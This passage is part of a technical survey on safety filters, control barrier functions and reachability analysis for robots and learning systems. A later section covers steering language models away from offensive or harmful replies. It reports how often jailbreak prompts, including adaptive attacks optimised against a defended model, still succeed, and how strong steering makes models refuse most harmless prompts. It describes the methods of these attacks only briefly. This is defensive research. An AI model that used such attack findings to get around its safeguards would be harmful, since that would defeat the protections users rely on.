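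A converged safety value function satisfies the CBF inequality wherever it is differentiable. According to the HJI equation, the best control can always stop the value from falling, which is more than the inequality requires inside the safe set. But an ordinary CBF must be differentiable everywhere, and the value function can have kinks. In *Viscosity CBFs*, Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025) extend the definition to functions with kinks and prove that the extended class contains exactly the functions that keep the system in the set and allow a smooth approach to its border.

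Choi and colleagues build the CBF's rate limit into the reachability equation, so the function that solves it has both properties. Learning such a function from experience is harder. Ganai and colleagues explain that the corresponding recursion needs a discount factor of at least 1, while the contraction that makes reinforcement learning converge needs a factor below 1. They describe this as an open challenge.

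CBFs can also make a system too cautious, because a valid CBF may mark only a small part of the true safe set as safe. For the car with b = 8, h = p − v²/8 is a valid CBF, but it keeps a car travelling at 20 m/s at least 50 m from the wall, twice the necessary distance. The extra distance lets a car that strays slightly inside this limit recover by braking harder than the 4 m/s² needed to stay on it, whereas a car inside the true tube will hit the wall even at full braking.

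When control inputs are limited, the main difficulty is often finding a large set. Chun and colleagues start from a small set in which a known backup controller keeps the system safe. They then use polynomial optimisation to find a larger set from which another controller can safely reach the small one. Under further conditions, the larger set can replace the small one in the filter, so the filter intervenes less.

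### Filtering a learner's actions

In reinforcement learning, a filter can operate from the first trial, so the learner can explore without crashing. But the filter can also hide information from the learner. At 26 m, a filter that picks the nearest safe action replaces every proposal below about 4 m/s² with 4 m/s². The learner gets the same reward and next state whether it proposed 0 or 3, so it can't tell from them that 3 was closer to being safe.

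*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing* and compares two designs. In one, the filter is part of the environment, and the network that estimates action values has to learn the filter's effect from experience. In the other, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and training computes gradients through it. These gradients carry no information in the direction of the correction. Aliasing did more harm in this second design in the paper's experiments.

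A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. In the example, the penalty for proposing 0 is then four times the penalty for proposing 3. With suitable remedies, a filter in the policy matched or outperformed one in the environment on a range of tasks. Markgraf and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable values, so aliasing affects how well the learner trains but doesn't limit what it could achieve.

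#### Does filtering limit performance?

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance that a learner can eventually reach. Their problem is to maximise expected reward while avoiding the failure set with probability 1. A perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the system in the largest safe set and replaces every other action with one that is. The theorem has three parts:

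- No trajectory leaves the safe set during training, whatever the learning algorithm.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary decision problems also converges with the filter, provided that its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. The environment and the filter together are simply another decision problem.
- A policy that is nearly optimal in the filtered environment is equally close to the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter.

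The last part holds because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions, so choosing the best of all proposals gives the same result as choosing the best safe action. Removing the unsafe actions doesn't make the best always-safe policy any worse, because no always-safe policy uses them.

The theorem assumes that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time, that rewards are bounded and that every episode starts in the safe set. Its most demanding assumption is that a perfect filter is available. With the 50 m limit from the earlier example, the learner could reach only the best performance possible under that limit. The policy also needs the filter even after training, because a driving policy may never learn to brake if the filter always brakes for it.

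Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside walls. They learned a safety value function with the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues and used it in two filters. One filter compared the value with a threshold tuned for each task. The other simulated the fallback policy for up to 100 steps and checked whether the car could nearly stop.

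The rollout filter had no violations in either task across five training runs. The value filter had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. The unfiltered methods were ordinary reinforcement learning, with episodes that ended on failure, and CPO, which limits average cost. Both filters matched or exceeded the unfiltered methods' rewards, and on the circle task the rollout filter's reward was significantly higher than any other method's.

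These results show that filtering need not reduce performance, but the setting was favourable. The car can reach safety by stopping, and the rollout filter predicts its motion with a simulator. The violation counts cover only the 100,000 or 150,000 steps used to train the task policy. Training the safety policy took another two million steps, and the counts exclude any crashes during them.

### Making the tube part of the objective

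Training can also discourage the learner from entering the tube, without any override of its actions. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains the policy to maximise reward while keeping its worst future violation at zero in states from which safety is possible. In all other states, it trains the policy to make the worst violation as small as possible.

The learner does not know in advance which states are doomed. As Ganai and colleagues explain, it therefore maximises

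R(s) − λ(s) H(s),

where R is the expected reward, H is the worst violation that the current policy will cause and λ(s) is a learned weight for each state. Where the policy can avoid violations, H falls to zero and only the reward matters. In a doomed state H stays positive, so the weight keeps growing until reducing the violation outweighs any reward. If the value estimates learn faster than the policy, and the policy faster than the weights, the method converges to a locally optimal policy.

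Minimising the worst violation does not guarantee a return to safety, because it allows endless smaller violations. RESPO, a later method for random dynamics, instead minimises the expected total violation in states where failure is unavoidable, which favours policies that leave the failure set if they can.

The usual constrained problem instead limits the average cost over all runs. This suits costs such as fuel, where only the total matters. But a limit of one crash in a hundred runs allows a policy to crash every time from the hardest 1 per cent of starting states. Ganai and colleagues add that choosing the limit takes tuning or prior knowledge of the environment. Oh and colleagues describe their problem as the special case in which the cost limit is zero.

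### One value for task and safety

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine reward and safety in a single value function. In October 2026 they proposed an update that, without disturbances or randomness, is

Q(s, u) = (1 − γ) min{ r, K g(s) } + γ min{ r + max_u′ Q(s′, u′), K S(s, u) }.

Here r is the reward for taking action u in state s, g is the margin, S is the discounted safety value of taking u and then following the current policy, and K is a scale factor. The full version also assumes the worst-case disturbance. The second minimum caps an action's value at K times its safety value.

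For example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the total discounted reward is at most 100. In some state, braking has a safety value of 0.5 and holding speed has a safety value of −0.5. With K = 1,000, the cap for braking is 500. The total discounted reward can't reach that cap, so it alone determines the value of braking. Holding speed is worth about −500, so the policy brakes. With K = 10, the cap for braking is only 5, which would hide most differences in reward between safe actions.

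According to the paper, K is large enough if it is at least

(2 − γ) r_max / ((1 − γ) m),

where r_max is the highest reward per step and m is the lowest safety value that any safe policy has in the safe set, computed with K = 1. For r_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and m = 0.5, this gives 202, but for m = 0.001 it gives 101,000. If m is zero, no finite K is sure to be enough. The loss then disappears as K grows only if policies that keep a small extra margin perform almost as well as the best ones.

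The safety value depends on the policy, which depends on the joint value. A small change in the joint value can abruptly change the preferred action, so the combined update may not be a contraction. Rao and colleagues therefore update the safety value faster than the joint value. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions and a large enough K, learning converges to the best reward that a safe policy can achieve.

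The proof assumes that the joint values end up close to ones that already separate safe actions from unsafe ones, so it does not show that learning succeeds from every starting point. It also assumes that unsafe actions have clearly negative safety values, which excludes the error in which discounting makes a state look safe when failure is unavoidable. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the learner can still crash during training.

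#### Evidence from exact and neural versions

In an exact test, a point on a line had to stay within one unit of the centre, while its reward favoured a position outside that limit. Rao and colleagues trained a policy without the filters and added them afterwards. They computed how far each method fell short of the best safe policy over 60,379 states, and found that no method caused a violation.

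| Method | Average loss of reward | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Switching filter | 0.452 | 0.820 |
| Nearest safe action | 0.301 | 0.507 |
| Joint value, K = 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint value, K = 10,000 | 0.541 | 3.039 |
| Joint value, K = 1,000 | 5.615 | 11.204 |

The joint value was perfect at the largest scale, but at the other scales it was worse on average than either filter. The theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns policies trained with the filter, so this test doesn't contradict it. A policy trained that way would converge to the best safe policy here, because the comparison standard comes from optimising over safe actions alone.

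The neural version, JointSAC, controlled simulated robots in 11 tasks while an adversary pushed them. Each result averages 1,500 runs. The table gives the reward for five of the tasks, with the average cost in brackets. PPO-Lagrangian is an average-cost method that adjusts a penalty during training, and its cost limit was set to zero here.

| Task | JointSAC | Switching filter | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
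| Hopper | 3,267 (0.03) | 1,170 (0.00) | 1,074 (0.97) |
| Walker | 2,870 (0.00) | 973 (0.00) | 3,963 (0.25) |
| Inverted pendulum | 999 (0.00) | 1,000 (0.00) | 506 (0.60) |
| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 1,783 (0.00) | 986 (0.01) | 2,214 (152.87) |
| Walker with speed limit | 1,842 (0.01) | 547 (0.35) | 1,583 (1.56) |

JointSAC earned more reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks, and its average cost never exceeded 0.03. This is good evidence against adding a switching filter to a policy trained without it, but the experiments did not include a policy trained with the filter. Rao and colleagues also tuned K for each task. They chose the largest value that caused neither violations nor unstable training, because a very large K can destabilise a neural network.

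Setting an average-cost limit to zero does not ensure that a learner meets it. With this limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than JointSAC on the half-cheetah task but spent an average of about 153 time steps per run in violation. The standard deviation across its five training runs was 341, so the average probably reflects one or two runs that failed badly.

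## Starting from labelled failures in images and text

The braking car's failure set has a simple formula, p ≤ 0. No such formula exists for sweets spilling from a bag, a toppling stack of blocks or a harmful reply from a chatbot, but people can recognise these failures. Engineers can therefore learn the failure set from labelled examples and then compute the BRT from it. The labels only need to mark failures that have already happened, because the reachability computation determines when a failure became unavoidable.

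### From labelled images to a safety filter

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for robots that rely on camera images and readings from their own joints. The method has four steps:

1. Train a *world model* on recorded observations and actions. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent state, which is a vector of numbers. A second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.
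2. Train a failure classifier on labelled latent states. It learns to score safe states above δ and failures below −δ, where δ is a positive constant. The score then serves as the margin function.
3. Learn a safety value function and a safety policy from *imagined* trajectories, which the world model generates without moving the robot.
4. Use the value function and the safety policy in a switching filter, which checks the predicted next latent state.

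The third step uses the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues. In the simplest experiment, each imagined trajectory started from a recorded image and lasted only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from the data.

The recordings have to include failures because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the world model can predict. The classifier's score is also a cruder margin than a distance. The classifier is trained to put scores on the correct side of ±δ, so the score may not fall steadily as a spill approaches.

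#### Tests in simulation

The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, a problem for which a grid solver can compute the true tube. The world model learned from 2,000 random drives, recorded as small images with the car's heading. Its value function misclassified 2.4 per cent of states, compared with 1.9 per cent for one that learned from the true state. It classified 1.4 per cent of the states where failure was unavoidable as safe, compared with 5 per cent for the true-state function. The image-based policy kept the car safe from 240 of the 250 starting states where this was possible, and the true-state policy did so from 246. The failure labels came from the simulator, so the test did not measure the effect of human labelling errors.

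When Nakamura and colleagues removed right turns from the training data, the filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. In effect, it had learned the tube of a car that cannot turn right. A learned tube therefore depends on both the machine's controls and the controls that appear in the data.

In the second test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the value function marked the state as unsafe at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. The table gives the results of 50 runs per method. SQRL is an earlier method that estimates the risk of a future violation and blocks actions above a chosen limit.

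| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The drop from 18 failures to 10 is encouraging, but the sample is small. The latent filter's clearer advantage over SQRL is that it reduced failures while still letting the robot finish.

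#### A bag of sweets

The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The data contained 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one, with the images labelled by hand. Nakamura and colleagues produced a policy that often spills by training it on demonstrations with a sealed bag, where lifting by the wrong end spilled nothing. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, and three of those spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in one of 15 runs, with or without the filter.

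The filter still worked when the bag had a different colour or lay on a black cloth, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder treats the bags as similar, but that the world model has never learned how the stiffer ones move. They give no formal guarantee, because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can affect the result.

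### Imagined states outside the training data

A world model can make plausible but wrong predictions about situations missing from its training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a car drives into an unfamiliar danger zone and the world model predicts that it will jump to a safe place. A value function trained on such predicted trajectories learns to rate driving into the zone as safe.

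The UNISafe method counts unfamiliar transitions as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next latent state, and the disagreement between them measures how unfamiliar a transition is. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the margin becomes negative. The BRT then also contains the states from which the robot cannot avoid an unfamiliar transition.

Conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to set the threshold, which limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. It does not limit the more dangerous opposite error, because there is no representative sample of situations missing from the data.

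Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. The robot failed in 41 per cent of runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, and 20 per cent with UNISafe. But UNISafe overrode 38 per cent of actions, compared with 7 per cent for the Nakamura filter, and unfinished runs rose from 1 to 8 per cent. A variant that did not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness failed slightly less often, in 18 per cent of runs, but left 28 per cent unfinished.

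### Constraints that change during use

A trained classifier has one fixed definition of failure, but a robot may have to keep objects out of an area in one task and collect them there in the next. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define the constraint at run time with an image of the unwanted outcome. The failure set then contains every latent state that is similar enough to that image.

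Raw latent states work poorly for this comparison, so another network learns to extract the features that matter for failure. The value function receives the constraint image as an extra input, and training uses random images from the recordings as constraints. Conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold so that the failure set includes a chosen share of the cases the user would consider failures. This guarantee covers the similarity measure but not the value function learned from it.

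In the car test, AnySafe accepted 8.2 per cent of the doomed states across 50 different constraints. A filter trained for a single obstacle accepted 4.1 per cent on that obstacle, so AnySafe's flexibility came with more errors. Without the additional network, AnySafe accepted 48 per cent.

Agrawal and colleagues tested AnySafe on a real robot that swept chocolates across a table, comparing it with three fixed filters, each trained for a different forbidden area. When the user chose an area between two of these areas, only AnySafe detected the danger. However, it works only for constraint images like those in the world model's training data.

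### Confident but wrong predictions

Disagreement between networks reveals an error only if the networks make different mistakes. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, September 2026) gives a counterexample in which a simulated car enters a slippery patch and moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. All the networks learned from normal roads, so they make the same wrong prediction, and their disagreement stays low until the car crashes. An alternative warning signal, which checks whether the value function is consistent with its own training target, also fails to react, because the value function and the target come from the same incorrect world model.

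Cao and Bansal instead measure the prediction error after every step, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value within that ball. If the predictions are accurate, the ball is small and the filter interferes little. In the slippery patch, the ball grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

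They also tested the method on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The experiment replayed recorded throws, half of them failures, in 480 runs across four filters and three conditions. When the world model received outdated images, the best competing filter rescued half as many failed throws as this method did. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it treated many states as unfamiliar.

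A theorem for the method limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings from the robot experiment and an episode of 300 steps, or 20 seconds, it guarantees with a probability of at least 75 per cent that this happens in no more than 51 per cent of steps. This guarantee is weak, and it covers prediction errors rather than accidents. The filter also becomes more cautious only after a prediction has turned out wrong, which is too late if the first large error comes at the moment of failure.

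### What the latent state leaves out

More data and wider error bounds cannot restore information that the encoder discards. Suppose an encoder reduces a single photograph to a latent state, and the car with b = 8 is 30 m from the wall. At 20 m/s it needs 25 m to stop and is safe, while at 25 m/s it needs 39 m and cannot stop in time. If the photographs look the same, the latent states are the same too, and any filter that relies on them must either let the fast car crash or brake the slow one unnecessarily.

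Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (November 2026) measured this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They sorted recorded transitions into cells with similar latent states and actions, and labelled each transition as safe or hazardous. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If a cell has nine safe transitions and one hazard, all nine count towards the overlap, because a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse them all to stop the hazard. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter must refuse to avoid accepting any recorded hazard.

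Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using the safety labels. In the first, a classifier uses the latent state of an unchanged world model, as Nakamura and colleagues did with the bag of sweets. In the second, the labels also influence the world model's training. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone. The task was to steer a ball through a maze with a block visible only in the camera images. They set every filter to accept about 2 per cent of hazardous actions.

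| Source of the latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.9% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72 per cent of the goals, but 48 per cent of all runs ended in a collision, compared with 7 per cent with the separate encoder.

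The unchanged world model's latent state did not retain information about the block, although the block appeared in the images. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the model's filter never distinguished the safe scene from the hazardous one. The filter still met the 2 per cent target over all hazards because most of them involved walls.

A classifier given the true state, including the block's position, still refused 26 per cent of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder, so missing information does not explain every refusal. Part of the encoder's advantage therefore comes from putting the information in a form that is easier to learn from. The results come from a single simulated maze, and the 2 per cent bound applies to random actions like those in the recordings, not to a planner's choices.

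The filter needs two safety margins for a guarantee about latent states to hold in the real world. The first must be proportional to the world model's prediction error, according to a 2025 result by Lutkus and colleagues that Mootz and colleagues cite. The second must cover the largest difference in safety between real states that share a latent state. In the photograph example, the slow car has 5 m to spare and the fast one is 9 m short, so the second margin would have to be 14 m. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

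### Reachability in a language model

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a reply is also a trajectory that may end in failure. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, applied reachability analysis to this process in a method called BRT-Align. Its parts correspond to those of the robot's filter as follows:

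| Element | Robot with a bag of sweets | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Latent state of the camera images | Activations (internal numbers) at layer 20 for the latest token |
| Dynamics | World model's prediction | The model's choice of its most likely next token |
| Control | Movement of the arm | A vector added to the activations |
| Failure set | Images that people labelled as spills | Text that a classifier rates as probably offensive |

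The activations for the latest token are an incomplete state, because the next token depends on the whole text so far. Two texts with the same state could therefore continue differently.

The paper's definition of the BRT includes the controls, but the value function that Karnik and Bansal learn leaves them out. It estimates the lowest margin the reply will reach if nobody intervenes, so it identifies the states from which one particular policy fails, not the BRT.

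#### Detecting and steering offensive replies

As a monitor for the model Llama2-7B, BRT-Align flagged 98.5 per cent of the replies that turned out unsafe, but also 25 per cent of those that stayed safe. On one set of test prompts, 14 per cent of this model's replies were unsafe. If the same rates hold there, about 60 per cent of the alarms would be false. A simpler version, trained only on whether the finished reply was offensive, gave fewer false alarms but detected problems later. Its first correct alarm came after 10 to 29 tokens on average, depending on the language model, compared with 7 to 12 for the main version.

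When the value falls below a threshold, BRT-Align samples vectors up to a maximum length and adds the one that gives the highest value. The table shows how often this made an otherwise unsafe reply safe, and how the share of safe replies changed over all prompts. The last two columns compare the maximum length of the added vector with the length of the longest activation vector at the same layer.

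| Model | Unsafe replies made safe | Safe replies, all prompts | Maximum change | Longest activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 85% | 92.0 → 96.8% | 100 | 80 |
| Llama2-7B | 73% | 90.1 → 95.9% | 120 | 3,024 |
| Ministral-8B | 69% | 92.5 → 96.6% | 80 | 218 |
| Falcon-7B | 54% | 96.1 → 97.0% | 120 | 117.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 98.1 → 98.3% | 4,000 | 14,144 |

On every model, two earlier steering methods, SAP and RE-Control, made fewer than half of the unsafe replies safe. But the changes are not always small, and for Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B the added vector can be longer than any activation vector it modifies. The rule also doesn't select for smaller changes. Some steered replies make little sense, such as one with a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a snowstorm.

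A classifier trained on tweets to detect offensive language both supplied the training labels and judged the results. The figures therefore show that steered text passes this classifier, but that text could still be harmful. For example, the classifier could rate politely worded instructions for a crime as safe.

### Steering with a barrier function

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) uses a control barrier function instead of a reachability computation. Its method, BarrierSteer, learns a function b of the activations that should be positive for safe replies and negative for unsafe ones. Each reply has one label that applies to all its tokens, so the harmless opening of a harmful reply also counts as unsafe. Any early warning comes from these labels, because the method does not calculate how a reply will continue.

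If b is too low, the program makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the CBF inequality. A formula gives this change directly, so it takes 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token, compared with 191 for SAP. The table shows results without and with BarrierSteer. The known attacks are nine kinds of prompt designed to elicit harmful replies. The training data included the same kinds of attack but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack optimises its prompts against the defended model.

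| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0% | 70 → 53% | 28.0 → 32.0% | 74.2 → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8% | 74 → 20% | 20.4 → 21.0% | 64.2 → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3% | 72 → 2% | 41.6 → 43.4% | 20.9 → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7% | 62 → 25% | 27.6 → 29.4% | 24.9 → 13.0% |

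The defence works well against known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeds more than half the time against Gemma-2-9B. Three models remain useful, but the maths score of Qwen2-1.5B falls by almost half, although the paper describes the models' usefulness as preserved. Steering Qwen2-1.5B more strongly cuts the adaptive attack's success rate to about 3 per cent, but the model then refuses 77 per cent of harmless prompts.

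Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the CBF inequality under a simplified model of how activations change from one token to the next. They state that the guarantee depends on b matching the intended notion of safety and does not extend to the generated text. When an adaptive attack succeeds, the learned function is wrong about the activations, or the simplified model is wrong about how they change.

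### Whether a harmful reply is ever inevitable

For the braking car, "inevitable" has a clear meaning because the brakes have a physical limit. But an engineer chooses the limit on changes to activations, and a higher limit may allow escape from more states. BRT-Align's results show that its alarms do not mark inevitable failures. If steering makes 85 per cent of the unsafe replies from Qwen2-1.5B safe, those replies were avoidable when steering began.

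BarrierSteer's simplified model goes further and lets the controller move the activations in any direction by any amount. The controller can therefore always hold a safe state where it is, so the BRT is no larger than the failure set, as for a vehicle without momentum. Stopping the reply has the same effect in practice. If the monitor can end the text before the next token, no harmful continuation is inevitable until the model has produced it.

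An alarm from BRT-Align is therefore best understood as a forecast of what the model will write if left alone. This is useful because a system can stop or redirect a reply before a user sees anything offensive. "Inevitable" would have its usual meaning if the system had to finish the reply and could make only changes up to a fixed size. Computing the BRT would then require searching for the best sequence of such changes, which Karnik and Bansal's value function does not do.

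## Inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations

Recordings of people doing a job safely are easier to collect than recordings of failures, which are often scarce. *Inverse constraint learning* (ICL) uses these safe demonstrations to infer a constraint that nobody has written down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy et al., 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, but whose owner may never think to specify this.

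The learner starts with demonstrations from an expert who obeys the constraint, the reward the expert was pursuing, and a simulator or model of the system. It returns a cost function c, which should be high where the constraint is broken and low elsewhere.

The learner needs the reward because a constraint and a preference can produce the same demonstrations. A driver who never exceeds 100 km/h may be obeying a speed limit or may dislike driving fast. If the driver's only aim is to arrive early, a limit is the better explanation. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this ambiguity as the reason methods generally assume a known reward. These methods then look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

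### What an avoided shortcut reveals

If an expert avoids behaviour that would have earned more reward, that behaviour is probably forbidden. Suppose a robot earns more reward for shorter routes, and the shortest route to its goal runs through cells A, B and C, but the expert takes a detour. At least one of the three cells is probably forbidden, but this demonstration doesn't show which. If experts on other tasks drive through A and C, only B can explain the detour.

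This reasoning works only where the expert could earn more reward by breaking the constraint. If no good route passes through a cell D, experts stay away from it whether or not it is off limits. An expert who overlooked the short route through B would also produce the same demonstration as one who deliberately avoided B.

### Training a policy and a constraint in turn

Kim and colleagues turn this reasoning into a game between two learners. One looks for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The other changes the constraint to penalise whatever the first learner does and the expert does not. The program repeats two steps:

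1. **Inner step.** Train a policy π to maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c), where J(π, f) is again the expected total of f and π_E is the expert's policy.
2. **Outer step.** Choose the c that maximises Σ_j [J(π_j, c) − J(π_E, c)] − R(c), where the sum covers all the policies trained so far and R is a penalty that stabilises the choice.

In the example, the first policy drives through A, B and C, so the outer step raises the cost of those cells. The next policy takes the second-best shortcut, and the outer step penalises that too, unless the expert also uses it. Earlier policies stay in the sum, so old shortcuts remain penalised.

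The inner step maximises r − λc, raising the weight λ while the policy's cost exceeds the limit. The outer step trains a neural network to output 1 for the learner's states and −1 for the expert's.

Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found over the rounds leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. This policy's violation of the true constraint exceeds the expert's by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the candidates, but it does not require an optimal expert. It does not show that the learner recovers the true constraint, because constraints that differ only in states the expert never visits can fit the demonstrations equally well.

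#### Why several tasks help

With a single task, the outer step tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. Training methods often add randomness to the policy, so the learner occasionally visits every state it can reach. The outer step can then increase its objective by penalising every state the expert did not visit.

Kim and colleagues therefore use K tasks with different rewards r_k but the same dynamics and constraint. The inner step trains one policy per task to maximise J(π_k, r_k) subject to J(π_k, c) ≤ 0. The outer step chooses the constraint c that maximises the cost gap between learners and experts, averaged over all tasks and all rounds so far. It considers only constraints that give every expert a total cost of zero or less. A state that is irrelevant to one task may lie on the expert's route in another, and penalising it would then count against the constraint. States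 that no expert visits in any task can still be wrongly forbidden.

The main test used a maze with ten goals and two starting positions. The simulated robot could pass through walls, but the experts did not. On a 10 × 10 grid, the true maze had 36 wall cells and 64 open ones. Every version of the method found all 36 wall cells, but the number of open cells that it mistook for walls varied:

| Constraint | Open cells marked as wall |
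|---|---|
| Learned from one task | 15 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 16 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 33 |
| Learned from all ten tasks together | 0 |

The false walls in the single-task version blocked seven of the ten goals. Combining ten separate constraints did not help, because each penalised routes that the other tasks needed. Joint training worked well here, but its ten goals covered the whole right-hand side of the maze, and the experiment did not test any task outside the training data.

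A guarantee for new tasks requires more data. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate constraints. A candidate that wrongly rules out the expert's behaviour in 10 per cent of tasks survives K randomly drawn tasks with probability 0.9ᴷ. Eliminating all such candidates with 95 per cent confidence requires 1,000 × 0.9ᴷ to be at most 0.05, which takes 94 tasks. A neural network can represent far more than 1,000 constraints.

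Identifying the constraint exactly is harder still. Kim and colleagues show that it requires as many suitably different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, which is 400 for a grid with 100 cells and four actions. They regard exact recovery as the wrong goal for realistic problems, since a learner needs the constraint to be correct only in states that its rewards might lead it to.

Recovering a constraint is much easier when an engineer already knows its general form. In two single-task tests with a simulated four-legged robot, the learner was told that the constraint was a linear function of speed or of position. From 20 demonstrations and ten rounds of training, it recovered a speed limit of 0.75 to within 0.006 and the slope of a boundary line to within 0.001.

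### Other ways to use the same evidence

#### Sampling better trajectories

In 2018 Glen Chou, Dmitry Berenson and Necmiye Ozay applied the shortcut argument directly. Their method samples trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations, then looks for a constraint that rules out every sampled trajectory and no demonstrated one. For a grid, this is an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers. Each cell has the value 1 if it is off limits and 0 otherwise. In the example, the detour requires A + B + C ≥ 1, and the other demonstrations set A and C to 0, so B must be 1.

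The result is easy to interpret, but the method needs good coverage of all the better trajectories. Kim and colleagues consider this infeasible for their robot, which has about 30 state variables and runs for more than 1,000 steps. They tested a modified version that searched for better policies and estimated the constraint only once, and it missed the speed limit by 0.246. Because they replaced both the sampler and the integer programme, this result supports repeated rounds of training but is weak evidence about how the original method performs on smaller problems.

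#### Choosing the most likely constraint

Many constraints often fit the same demonstrations. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) rank these constraints by how likely each makes the demonstrations. They assume that the expert chooses a trajectory with probability proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward, so trajectories with higher reward are more likely.

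Suppose three routes have rewards of −2, −3 and −4, and all ten demonstrations follow the second route. Without a constraint, the model gives this route a probability of 24 per cent, so the probability of ten such choices in a row is less than one in a million. Ruling out the best route raises the route's probability to 73 per cent, and ruling out the worst as well raises it to 100 per cent. The likelihood is therefore highest when every route the expert did not take is forbidden, even though an expert has no reason to take the worst route anyway.

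Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability from routes the expert did not take. The program stops when the next constraint would reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed trajectories by less than a threshold. In the example, ruling out the best route reduces the divergence by 1.09, and ruling out the worst reduces it by another 0.31. The program would accept only the first constraint at a threshold of 0.5, but both at their setting of 0.1.

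Before scoring a candidate, the program also removes every action that leads to a state with no permitted action, and repeats this until nothing changes. The same marking procedure computes a backward reachable tube on a grid.

In one test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle in a room. The program first learned a reward from walks through the empty room. It then correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but missed some of its cells and wrongly marked three others. The method needs demonstrations without any violations, because the program can't mark a cell as part of an obstacle if anyone has walked through it even once.

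Later versions use a neural network to estimate the probability that each step is allowed, and multiply these probabilities along the trajectory. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, point out that this can make a learner too cautious. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 99 per cent probability of being allowed, the probability for the whole trajectory is only 37 per cent.

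#### Optimality conditions and imagined alternatives

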